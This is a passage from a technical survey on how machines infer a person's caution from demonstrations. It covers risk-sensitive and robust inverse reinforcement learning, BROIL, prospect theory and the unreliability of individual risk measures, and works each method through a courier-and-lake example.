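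The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, looks for a single curve that fits. It starts with a guess and finds the best policy for it. It then raises the curve at totals the demonstrator reaches more often than that policy does, and lowers it at totals the policy reaches more often. After each step, it adjusts the curve so that it never decreases and is nowhere too steep. If the algorithm started from a straight line, its policy would cross on every trip. The courier earns 6 far more often than that policy would, so the algorithm would raise U(6).

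The search would settle near U(6) = 8, where the road and the lake are equally good and the shortfall is zero. A strongly risk-averse courier who crosses on 10% of trips through inattention would therefore look almost indifferent between the routes. The model has no term for error, so slips lower its estimate of the courier's risk aversion. This seriously limits its use for separating caution from mistakes, and more days of the same log would not fix the problem.

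The guarantees for both algorithms are worst-case bounds that grow quickly. For TRACTOR-UL, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 16. In simulations, the number of steps needed grew with the number of environments but not with the number of states or actions, as the theory predicts.

Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards. The participants knew all the odds and stated their choices for different states, steps and amounts already won. Ten of the 15 participants' answers depended on past winnings. No Markovian model can reproduce such answers, so they are direct evidence against the usual assumption, although the sample is small and not typical of the public.

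Giving different answers at different amounts is weaker evidence for a utility curve over the total, because someone who answers many similar questions carelessly will also do this, and so will someone who gambles freely until reaching a target. To support the utility model, the answers would have to change in the direction that a single curve predicts. When Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on the participants' answers, it converged fastest with very large steps. They attribute this partly to the many curves that fit choices from a single environment.

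### Copying the whole distribution of returns

A machine that only has to behave like the demonstrator may not need the curve that describes the demonstrator's attitude to risk. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) seeks a policy whose returns have the same distribution as the demonstrator's, including the spread and the bad outcomes as well as the average.

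The two-trip courier shows that an average can hide differences in risk. This courier earns 20 on 64% of days, 10 on 16% and 6 on 20%, an average of 15.6. A copy that always crosses on the first trip, then crosses on a random 80% of second trips regardless of how the first trip went, has the same average. But the copy earns nothing on 3.2% of days, which never happens to the courier.

The method compares two distributions of returns by their *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average shift in returns that would turn one into the other. Here the distance is about 1.4. A small distance guarantees that the averages and CVaRs are also similar, though the guarantee for CVaR weakens at low α. Earlier risk-sensitive methods matched only the average and the CVaR at one chosen level.

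A policy that looks only at the state, the step and the running total of reward can exactly match any demonstrator's distribution of returns, however complicated the demonstrator's use of the past. The first algorithm, RS-BC, estimates this policy by counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state with each rounded total. The second, RS-KT, requires the environment's transition probabilities. It estimates the distribution of returns from the demonstrations, then solves a linear program to find the policy whose distribution is closest to that estimate.

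Lazzati and Metelli compared the two methods with ordinary behavior cloning and MIMIC-MD, a standard method that is given the transition probabilities. Each test used 50 randomly generated problems with two states, two actions and five steps, so returns ranged from 0 to 5. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between each method's distribution of returns and the demonstrator's.

| Method | Demonstrator uses the past, 20 demonstrations | Same, 10,000 demonstrations | Demonstrator ignores the past, 20 demonstrations | Same, 10,000 demonstrations |
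|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.102 | 0.004 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.011 | 0.118 | 0.010 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.068 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

When the demonstrator used the past, the two standard methods stopped improving at about 0.07. When the demonstrator ignored it, behavior cloning did slightly better than the new methods because it had fewer quantities to estimate. In problems with 300 states, RS-BC made almost no progress between 20 and 10,000 demonstrations. The distribution estimate that RS-KT relies on kept improving, from 0.169 to 0.008, but the researchers did not run the full algorithm at that size.

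All the demonstrators in these tests were simulated. The method also assumes that the rewards are known. Lazzati and Metelli show that a moderate number of demonstrations would be enough in principle when the rewards are unknown and the odds are known, but they have no practical algorithm for this case.

Matching returns doesn't involve working out why the courier behaves as they do, so it copies mistakes as well as caution. It also ties the machine to the old conditions. If the ice becomes certain to hold, a machine that still aims for the old distribution will keep taking the road on most trips to earn 6 as often as the courier used to.

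### Inferring rewards that vary

The payoff of an action can be uncertain, as when a customer tips unpredictably. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) therefore infers a probability distribution of rewards for each state and action. Ordinary IRL looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's average return is at least as high as the learner's. This method uses a stricter condition, which economists call *first-order stochastic dominance*. For every amount, the demonstrator must be at least as likely as the learner to earn more than that amount. The method adjusts the reward distributions to reduce violations of this condition while training a policy that maximizes a risk measure, usually CVaR at α = 0.05.

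In a five-by-five grid, a simulated risk-averse agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward varied widely. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method found that both goals were valuable and that the reward at one of them varied. A Bayesian method that matched only averages missed the variation and assigned a high reward to a corner that had no reward.

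The researchers then tested the method on simulated robots that faced occasional large penalties, such as for running too fast. From ten demonstrations by a risk-averse expert, it learned policies that scored 3,469 on a running robot and 886 on a hopping one, close to the expert's 3,540 and 892. Behavior cloning scored 2,828 and 346. On the running robot with ordinary fixed rewards, a rival method with extra data scored 11,231 against the new method's 7,779, but the new method caught up when it had as much data.

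A third test used 159 recordings of mice moving freely around an arena. The method inferred reward distributions from behavior alone, and their averages had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. This correlation is modest but stronger than those from the comparison methods. The shape of the inferred distributions was also closer to the dopamine data.

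The designer chooses the risk measure in advance, so the method does not learn how cautious the demonstrator is. This choice affects what it infers about the rewards. Suppose a learner doesn't know how often the lake fails and must infer it from the courier's preference for the road. If it assumes CVaR at α = 0.4, it will infer a failure rate above 16%, but at α = 0.05 it will infer only that the rate is above 2%. Wu and colleagues report that the results change little as long as the assumed measure is not too far from the expert's real preference, but someone studying an unfamiliar person does not know that preference. They leave learning the measure from demonstrations to future work.

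### Caution from the threat of ruin

A person can also choose the safe option without disliking risk, because one loss would rule out all later gains. Suppose the courier has a contract for 20 trips, and the company will dismiss them after the first lost parcel. The courier wants only to maximize average total earnings. Crossing gains an average of 2 on the current trip but carries a 20% chance of losing all later earnings, so it is worthwhile only if those later earnings average less than 10.

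We work backward from the end of the contract. On the last trip, there are no later earnings to lose, so the courier crosses and expects 8. On the second-to-last trip, the later earnings are 8, so the courier crosses again and expects 0.8 × (10 + 8) = 14.4. With three or more trips left, the later earnings are above 10 and the road is better. The courier therefore takes the road on the first 18 trips, crosses on the nineteenth, and crosses on the twentieth if the nineteenth parcel isn't lost.

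The courier detours on about 90% of the logged trips despite having linear utility. An observer could identify the cause from the order of the trips, because all the crossings come at the end. Removing the threat of dismissal would also reveal the cause, since the courier would then cross every time. A machine that inferred a dislike of risk would keep detouring even after the company removed the threat.

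Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyze this effect in general. Their agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it must stop when the budget reaches zero. They prove that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the option with the highest average reward, as if it could never run out. With a small budget and many steps to go, the agent favors survival, even if that means a lower reward now.

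With a small budget and few steps left, the agent can become reckless, because it cannot lose more than its budget. In one example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied, and the user leaves if satisfaction runs out. A moderate answer averages 7 points. A very detailed one averages 4.5, because it has a 5% chance of losing 100. But if the user has 10 points of satisfaction left and one round remains, no answer can lose more than 10. The detailed answer then averages 9 and the moderate one 8, so the assistant picks the detailed one. Over a long conversation with the same small budget, it would instead begin with a safe request for more information.

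The user may still suffer the full harm of a terrible answer. Raising the penalty for it would not help, because the assistant's loss is already capped at 10. The designer would have to increase the reward for a safe alternative.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave a small gambling problem to several language models. A player starts with $1 and has three rounds. Each round, the player can take a certain $1 or flip a coin to win or lose $10, and the game ends if the money runs out. Players who flip first finish with an average of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for those who first take the certain dollar. Three reasoning models, OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose to flip when told to take as much time as they needed, but took the certain dollar when told to answer quickly.

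The researchers describe the test as qualitative, and a handful of answers cannot show how often this happens. The quick answers are still a clear example of a choice that looks cautious but could be improved. The prompt gave the same goal and odds both times, and the models changed their choice when they had time to calculate.

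## Robust inference: guarding against bad data, a wrong world model and an uncertain goal

Engineers call a method *robust* if it still works when one of its assumptions fails. Researchers have used the name "robust IRL" for methods that guard against three quite different failures: some of the demonstrations may be bad, the demonstrator's world may differ from the learner's, or the demonstrations may leave the goal uncertain. These safeguards sound well suited to a careful demonstrator. In fact, a guard against bad data can delete the demonstrator's caution, and a guard against an uncertain goal adds caution that the demonstrator may not share. (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) uses the name in yet another sense, for errors in what the learner sees, such as logging a road trip as a crossing.)

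### Bad demonstrations

Most taxi drivers take efficient routes, but a newcomer may misjudge the roads, and a dishonest driver may take a detour to raise the fare. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) presents a method for data like this, in which most actions are close to optimal and a few are far off. The method gives each logged action a reliability between 0 and 1 that multiplies the expected returns in the Boltzmann formula, so each action in effect has its own β. It alternates between estimating the rewards and re-estimating the reliabilities. The prior pulls most reliabilities toward 1 but lets a few fall close to 0, so those few actions have almost no influence on the estimated rewards. On simulated data and real vehicle routes, the method learned rewards more accurately than earlier methods.

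Unlike a taxi's detour, which may well be noise, a courier's detour may be deliberate. Suppose the cube-root courier makes 100 trips. On 95 days the ice holds with probability 0.95, and the courier crosses. On the 5 days after a thaw, the probability is only 0.8, and the courier takes the road. With the listed payoffs and a β of 1, the formula gives each crossing a probability of 97% and each detour 12%. Lowering a detour's reliability to 0 raises its probability to 50%, so a learner that looks for outliers will tend to discount the detours. It then learns from 95 crossings that look like those of a courier who maximizes the average payoff. The 5 detours were its only evidence of how the courier treats dangerous ice, and a machine that plans without them will cross after a thaw.

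The learner could keep the detours as evidence if it were allowed to change the reward for a lost parcel. A reward of about −14.7 fits the 100 trips best. But if the starting assumption doesn't count against low reliabilities, treating the 5 detours as noise makes the log about three times as probable as that reward does. Whether the learner keeps the detours therefore depends on how strongly the starting assumption favors high reliabilities.

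Such a method discards rare behavior, whether or not it is careless. In the original log, 90% of trips are detours, so a learner that can choose the rewards would probably pick ones that favor the road and mark the crossings as noise. This would be correct if the crossings were slips.

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) instead learns its weights from how well the imitator performs. Its demonstrations may come from a mixture of expert, mediocre and even malicious policies. The method gives each action a confidence, trains an imitator on the weighted data, scores the imitator, and adjusts the confidences to improve the score. Whether the imitator learns the courier's caution therefore depends on the scoring rule. If the designer scores the imitator by its average payoff, giving the courier's detours no weight raises the score from 6.2 to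 8. If the designer counts lost parcels heavily enough, the procedure removes the crossings instead.

### A demonstrator in a different world

Even a flawless demonstration can mislead a learner if the same actions carry different risks for it. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied this problem for a version of maximum-entropy IRL that tries to visit each state as often as the demonstrator did. Suppose a bolder courier always crosses the ice and loses 20% of the parcels, but the ice never breaks under the learner. To match the courier's record, the learner has to lose 20% of its parcels on purpose.

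In general, the damage has an upper limit:

$$|V_1 - V_2| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T^L, T^E)$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the learner's average returns after demonstrations from its own world and from the other world, respectively. $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The mismatch $d$ is the sum of the differences in each outcome's probability between the two worlds, for the action where this sum is largest. For the two lakes it is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the limit is then 36 times the largest reward, but the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 20 times that reward. At this γ, the formula is therefore informative only for mismatches below about 0.22.

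As a remedy, Viano and colleagues add an imaginary opponent during training, which takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. If the opponent is in control 20% of the time, its moves account for the lost parcels in the record, so the learner can try to deliver all of its own. In a three-state problem much like this one, an opponent of exactly the right strength removes the loss completely.

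Another test used grid maps, with up to 20% of moves made random in the demonstrator's world and up to 10% in the learner's. As the demonstrator's world became noisier, the standard method's return fell, while the robust method's return stayed closer to that of a planner that knew the true reward. When that noise was low, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one, because it was guarding against a very small difference between the two worlds.

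This protects a learner from copying the demonstrator's accidents but does not identify the demonstrator's reasons. Both versions aim to match where the demonstrator went, so a cautious courier's detours are recorded only as time spent on the road. The designer sets the opponent's strength, so any extra care in the learner's policy reflects the designer's guess about the mismatch.

Another approach is to infer what the demonstrator believed. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs about the world together. Before looking at the choices, their method gives each candidate θ, a pair of reward and beliefs, a weight that depends on how well the beliefs predict what actually happened:

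$$P(\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\kappa \sum_{t} \log \hat P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

$\hat P_\theta$ is the probability the demonstrator would have given to the state that came next. A large κ means the designer expects the demonstrator's beliefs to be accurate, while a κ near 0 allows almost any beliefs.

In 100 trips, the original courier takes the detour 90 times and crosses the lake 10 times, and 8 of the crossings succeed. At β = 1, this detour rate implies that crossing is worth 3.80 to the courier. A courier who believes the ice holds half the time and dislikes stepping on it by 1.20 fits exactly. So does a courier who believes the true 80% and dislikes stepping on it by 4.20. The outcomes of the 10 crossings favor the 80% belief by a factor of 6.9 raised to the power κ. At κ = 10, this is over 200 million to one, so the learner settles on the 80% belief and the dislike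 of 4.20. A machine that knows the true odds then values crossing at 3.80 and stays on the road. At κ = 0.001, the factor is almost exactly 1, so the outcomes barely distinguish the two beliefs. If the learner happens to settle on the 50% belief, the machine values crossing at 8 − 1.20 = 6.80 and crosses the lake.

The designer's trust in the courier's beliefs can therefore determine the route. Neither explanation fits the cube-root courier, who knows the odds and does not dislike ice. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that either a high reward or falsely optimistic beliefs can explain the same action, and that their weighting only partly resolves this ambiguity. In a five-by-five grid with one goal, they expressed the inferred reward as the probability that each square was the goal. At κ = 0.001, the true goal received a probability of only 0.21, and the learner inferred that the expert believed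 it could make impossible diagonal moves, mostly toward the goal. The true goal's probability was 0.43 at κ = 0.5 and 0.41 at κ = 10.

A large κ has the useful side effect of keeping the learner near what the data cover. It ties the beliefs to the recorded data but leaves them free elsewhere, where the fitting procedure makes them as unfavorable as possible. The learner therefore plans as if leaving the data would go badly. On simulated robots, with ten expert demonstrations per task, the two algorithms of Wei and colleagues beat the earlier methods in six of nine settings. These tests measured performance and did not include demonstrators with false beliefs. Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

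A learner may also be wrong about what the demonstrator was able to do. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick and, despite their best efforts, spills most of a cup of coffee. A robot that compares this attempt with every motion the arm could make may conclude that the person wanted to spill, but it can infer that they wanted to keep the cup upright if it compares the attempt only with similar or simpler motions.

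Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a person who always picks the best available option, overestimating the options can make the robot certain of the wrong goal, while the worst result of underestimating them is that it learns nothing. For example, if the courier has no boots for the ice, the road is the only option. A learner that assumes the courier could have crossed the lake may become certain that the courier dislikes it, while a learner that leaves out the lake crossing stays undecided. Waiting for people to reveal their options takes too long, since with two possible motions and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

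### An uncertain goal

A learner that is uncertain about the goal still has to act. Suppose a machine takes over the deliveries before anyone has watched the courier choose a route at the lake. It has the odds and the usual payoffs, but not the harm a lost parcel does to the customer. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to a loss doing no harm and 0.1 to a loss doing 60 units of harm, perhaps because the parcel contains medicine. Crossing the lake is worth 8 if a loss does no harm and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 if it does. The road is worth 6 either way.

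In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) estimate how much a policy could lose because the learner has the wrong goal. They draw many rewards from the distribution that Bayesian IRL infers from the demonstrations. For each reward, they compute how far the policy's average return falls short of the best possible. They sort these losses and report a high one, such as the 95th percentile, with a small allowance for the limited number of samples. This figure is the *value at risk*. Always crossing loses nothing if parcels are cheap and 6 − (−4) = 10 if they are costly, so its value at risk at 95% is 10. Always taking the road loses 2 if parcels are cheap and nothing if they are costly, so its value at risk is 2.

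On 200 random grid maps, this method gave an average bound of 0.94 from a single demonstration, compared with 142.59 from an earlier formula. This method's bound held in 98% of cases. The earlier formula would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to give a bound as low.

In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies by a bound, which was 0.85 for a careful policy, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A simpler worst-case bound ranked the careful policy last because it stayed in the right-hand lane more than the demonstrator had.

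These bounds still depend on β. When the demonstrator made a random move 20% of the time, values of β between 1 and 10 gave reliable bounds. At β = 50, the bound was often lower than the true loss, because the learner treated the random moves as deliberate.

Value at risk also ignores how bad the cases beyond its cutoff are. At the 85% level, the value at risk of crossing is 0, and it would still be 0 if a lost parcel might cost 6,000. Many earlier methods for safe imitation instead planned only for the worst reward consistent with the demonstrations. A machine using such a method would stay on the road even if the chance that losing the parcel would be costly were one in a million.

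Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise known as BROIL. It chooses the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V(\pi,R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(\pi,R)\big]$$

V(π, R) is the expected return of policy π if R is the true reward. Both the average and the CVaR are taken over hypotheses about the reward. At λ = 1 the objective is the average return over all hypotheses, and at λ = 0 it is the average over only the fraction α of hypotheses under which the policy does worst.

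At the lake, the average score for crossing is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−4) = 6.8, which beats the road's 6. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth is split equally between the hypothesis that crossing scores −4 and the hypothesis that it scores 8, so the CVaR of crossing is (0.1 × (−4) + 0.1 × 8)/0.2 = 2, which is below the road's 6. The full score for crossing is 6.8λ + 2(1 − λ), so the machine crosses only if λ is above 0.83. Unlike a worst-case planner, it takes into account the probability of the −4 hypothesis. Even at λ = 0, it would cross if that probability fell below 3.3%.

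The machine's caution comes from the designer, who chose both α and λ, and not from the courier. Within each hypothesis, the machine averages over what might happen on the ice, as a risk-neutral planner would. It is cautious only about which goal is correct. Brown, Niekum and Petrik write that they "do not try to match the demonstrator's risk sensitivity". If the customer confirms that a lost parcel carries no penalty, the machine crosses the ice, but the cube-root courier would still take the road.

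Which policy counts as most cautious also depends on the benchmark. BROIL can score a policy by its return or by how much it gains or loses relative to the demonstrator. Suppose the machine uses the second score and the demonstrator is a courier who always crosses. Crossing then scores 0, while taking the road scores −2 if parcels are cheap and +10 if they are costly. Parcels are cheap in all of the worst fifth of hypotheses for the road, so its CVaR is −2 and crossing is the most cautious policy.

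The choice of score affected the route taken in a test on a small grid, where one demonstration suggested that red squares were worse than white ones but not by how much. The version scored relative to the demonstrator avoided red at λ = 0 and took shortcuts through it as λ rose. The version scored directly on returns took a shortcut through a red square even at λ = 0, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a longer path would cross more of them.

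*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous movement. In one simulated task, a robot had to collect trash while staying out of a gray area, and it learned from three comparisons between demonstrations. In another, a robot arm had to reach a target, and sometimes a region that no demonstration had entered lay in its path. The table gives averages per episode.

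| Method | Trash collected | Steps in gray area | Steps in unknown region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROIL for continuous movement | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |
| Plans for the average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Plans for the most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Averse to chance outcomes, one reward | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Behavior cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |

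The demonstrations did not determine the value of the unknown region, so the sampled rewards for it ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The average and most likely rewards both happened to be positive for that region, and the arms that relied on them often entered it. The BROIL arm mostly stayed out, which is sensible if the region contains something fragile but wasteful if the region is harmless.

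The trash result is for the best of several values of λ, which makes the method look better. The arm results come from only three training runs and vary widely, so the small difference at the target between BROIL and planning for the average reward is weak evidence. The method that was averse to chance outcomes did poorly in both tasks, but so did the risk-neutral method it was built on, so we can't conclude from its scores that this kind of caution was the problem.

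The more recent method of Kim and colleagues (2026) returns a set of possible rewards without probabilities, so a machine using it must still choose how to hedge. In the courier example, a machine that planned for the lowest value of the lake in that set would take the road, while one that planned for the highest would cross the lake.

### Asking for more demonstrations

A machine can also try to reduce its uncertainty. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, suggested that a robot has seen enough demonstrations when the value at risk of its policy falls below a chosen limit. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used value at risk to choose what the robot asks about. The robot finds the situation where its current policy has the highest value at risk, asks a person what to do there,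 updates its distribution over rewards, and repeats until the value at risk is below the limit in every situation. On grid maps, this reduced losses faster than asking about the situations where the robot was least sure of the right action.

At the lake, the machine would ask the courier which route to take. Suppose the cube-root courier answers "the road". At β = 1, a courier who thought losses cost nothing would give this answer only 12% of the time, while one who thought they cost 60 would almost always give it. This single answer raises the probability that the courier thinks losses cost 60 from 10% to 48%. After nine answers of "the road" and one of "the lake", the odds in favor of that hypothesis are more than 1,000 to 1.

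The machine now takes the road because it is almost certain that a lost parcel costs 60. In fact, a loss costs nothing and the courier dislikes the gamble, but none of the machine's hypotheses allows for this. Hedging does not help once nearly all the probability is on one wrong hypothesis. The value at risk of taking the road has fallen to zero, so the machine stops asking.

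## How cautious people are, and how much of the measured caution is noise

A designer who wants the machine to consider that the courier may dislike the gamble has to decide how strong that dislike is likely to be. Psychologists and economists have measured this dislike for decades. Their results agree fairly well about averages but poorly about individuals, and some of what they recorded as caution was careless answering.

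### Prospect theory's pattern

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, is the best-known description of how people choose between gambles. Ratliff and Mazumdar gave their simulated passengers the theory's value curve, which measures gains and losses from a reference point. The theory also replaces each probability with a *decision weight*. *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries* (2026) explains that people overweight sure outcomes relative to probable ones, so they tend to take the sure option when they stand to gain.

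In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted the theory to the choices of 25 graduate students. In their median estimates, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25x^0.88. The weight on a gain with probability p is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\big(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\big)^{1/0.61}}$$

For losses, 0.69 replaces 0.61.

A courier with these values would treat an 80% chance as 61%. The lake is then worth 0.607 × 10^0.88 ≈ 4.61 and the road 6^0.88 ≈ 4.84, so this courier takes the road. The caution comes almost entirely from the weight, because with the true 80% the same curve would value the lake at 6.07. A learner that explained the detour by a power curve alone would infer a power below 0.437, when the real one is 0.88.

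The weights can also make people bold. A 5% chance counts as 13%, so if the ice held on only 5% of days and a crossing paid 100, the lake would be worth 7.57 and this courier would cross. The average payoff would be 5, less than the road's certain 6, so no concave utility curve would produce that choice. *Risk Attitude in the DuLong Minority Ethnicity of China* describes the *fourfold pattern*, in which people gamble on unlikely gains and likely losses, and play safe with likely gains and unlikely losses.

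Whether an outcome is a gain or a loss depends on the reference point. The next table applies the 1992 values to the usual payoffs for a courier who counts from zero, one who regards the road's 6 as normal pay, and one who feels entitled to 10.

| Reference point | Value of road | Value of lake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.84 | 4.61 | road |
| 6 | 0 | −0.74 | road |
| 10 | −7.62 | −4.39 | lake |

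If the company paid 10 in advance and took back 4 for a road trip or 10 for a lost parcel, the final payoffs wouldn't change, but the courier might well start crossing. A log of routes and payoffs doesn't record how the company described the pay.

The main pattern has held up in later tests. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions, and the results replicated for 94% of the items, though often with smaller effects. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025) repeated a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1986 and found risk-averse choices in 84% of cases for gains and 56% for losses. The difference is large and in the predicted direction, but most people still chose the safer option when facing a loss. A learner could reasonably start from prospect theory's averages, as long as a modest amount of data can move it away from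 them.

### Unknown odds and other countries

The courier who plans for the worst figure the villagers mention is averse to ambiguity, not to known risk. Besides the two urns described earlier, Daniel Ellsberg proposed a puzzle in 1961 with a single urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win on red than on black, which suggests they think black is less likely than red. But they would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely than red. In both cases they prefer the bet whose odds they know.

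Careless answers can produce the same pattern. In the two-urn version, someone who tosses a coin for each answer will choose the known urn both times 25% of the time, and the unknown urn both times just as often. Evidence of a real aversion therefore has to come from the difference between the number of people who choose the known urn twice and the number who choose the unknown urn twice. Experiments find such a difference, but not for every kind of bet. In a 2015 survey of the research, Trautmann and van de Kuilen reported aversion to unknown odds mainly for fairly likely gains, and often a preference for unknown odds when gains were unlikely. For example, a courier who avoids ice of unknown strength might still buy a ticket in a lottery with unknown odds.

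Attitudes to risk also vary between countries. L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) tested 2,939 people in 30 countries and found that those in poorer countries were on average more willing to take risks. Falk and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries and found larger differences within countries than between them. Knowing the courier's nationality would therefore improve a learner's first guess only a little.

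### Why one curve cannot cover small and large gambles

Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) proves that a utility curve fitted to the courier's everyday choices can be badly wrong for bigger decisions. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility, with a concave curve over total wealth, and at every level of wealth refuses an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110. The same person must then refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining any amount, even a billion.

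A few lines of arithmetic are enough to derive this. Call the value of the last 100 the person owns *r*.

1. Since the person refuses the gamble, the next 110 must be worth less than *r*.
2. After becoming 110 richer, the person would refuse again, so the following 110 is worth less than the last 100 of the first 110. On a flattening curve, that last 100 is worth at most 10/11 of the whole 110. Each further block of 110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the one before, and all possible gains together are worth less than *r*(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11*r*.
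3. In the other direction, each 100 is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the 100 that lies 200 above it. Losing 1,000 therefore costs at least 2*r*(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2*r*.

No gain can make up for the loss, because 12.2*r* is more than 11*r*. If the person refuses the small gamble only until they are 10,000 richer, they would still need a prize of more than 700,000 to accept the large one.

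Many people would turn down the small gamble, but hardly anyone would turn down a coin toss between losing 1,000 and gaining a million. Their caution about small sums must therefore come from something other than a concave utility function over wealth.

Suppose a learner explains the courier's detour at the lake with the exponential curve 1 − exp(−0.2x), which values the road at 0.699 and the lake at 0.692. This curve is equally cautious at every level of wealth. The fitted model predicts that the courier would refuse a bet with equal chances of losing 4 and gaining a million.

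Economists disagree about how much of expected utility theory this argument rules out. Schechter (2006) recounts a reply by Cox and Sadiraj that the problem arises if utility depends on total wealth, but not if it depends on income. The cube-root courier's utility depends on income, because the curve applies to one trip's pay and starts again at zero on the next trip. If the curve applied to the courier's savings as well, the courier would cross, just as with the flat bonus. The reply lets us keep the curve, but the learner now has to find out what the courier counts as income, and whether the courier would see a large loss as a bad day's pay or as a threat to savings.

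Replacing expected utility with another theory doesn't necessarily help. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, prove that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to general theories of this kind. CVaR can explain why someone refuses the small gamble but accepts reasonable large ones, but only if the learner assumes that the person considers each gamble separately from their other risks. At α = 0.9, the small gamble has a CVaR of (0.5 × (−100) + 0.4 × 110)/0.9 ≈ −6.7, so the person refuses it. The same person sensibly accepts an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining any amount above 1,250. But if the person also owns a house whose price might move by tens of thousands, and CVaR is applied to their total wealth, the small gamble hardly changes the worst 90% of outcomes. CVaR then values the gamble at nearly its average gain of 5, and the person should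 accept it.

A learner should estimate caution at the scale where the machine will act. The lake log may be a good guide to a lake that pays 12, but a machine shouldn't use it to decide how to invest the courier's pension.

### Measures of the same person disagree

Even at similar stakes, one measurement of a person's caution may not predict another. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. Some were self-reports, such as whether they generally take risks. Others were tasks, mostly with real money, in which people chose between lotteries or pumped up a simulated balloon. The third kind were counts of real activities such as smoking, drinking and gambling. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

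Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, similarly analyzed existing data from 579,114 people and 358 measures. The table compares the average correlations in the two studies, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In the last three rows, the column for Frey and colleagues gives the correlation between the two sessions, and the other column gives an estimated reliability, which is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

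| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports with each other | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Activities with each other | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Tasks with each other | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-reports with tasks | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Stability of self-reports | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Stability of activities | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Stability of tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

If the last figure is right, about three quarters of the differences between people on a typical task are random error, so a learner shouldn't conclude much about one person from one short task. The average over many people can be accurate even when individual scores are not, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of human caution is error.

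Random error also lowers the agreement between tasks. Two tasks with a reliability of 0.25 would correlate at 0.25 even if they measured the same attitude. The correlation of 0.20 in the larger data set is not far below that, so error alone might explain most of the disagreement there. It can't explain the disagreement in the data of Frey and colleagues. By the same reasoning, their tasks could correlate at about 0.46, but the average correlation was 0.08. Frey and colleagues ranked every participant from most to least risk-taking on each task, and the average ranks looked almost the same as if they had shuffled the names.

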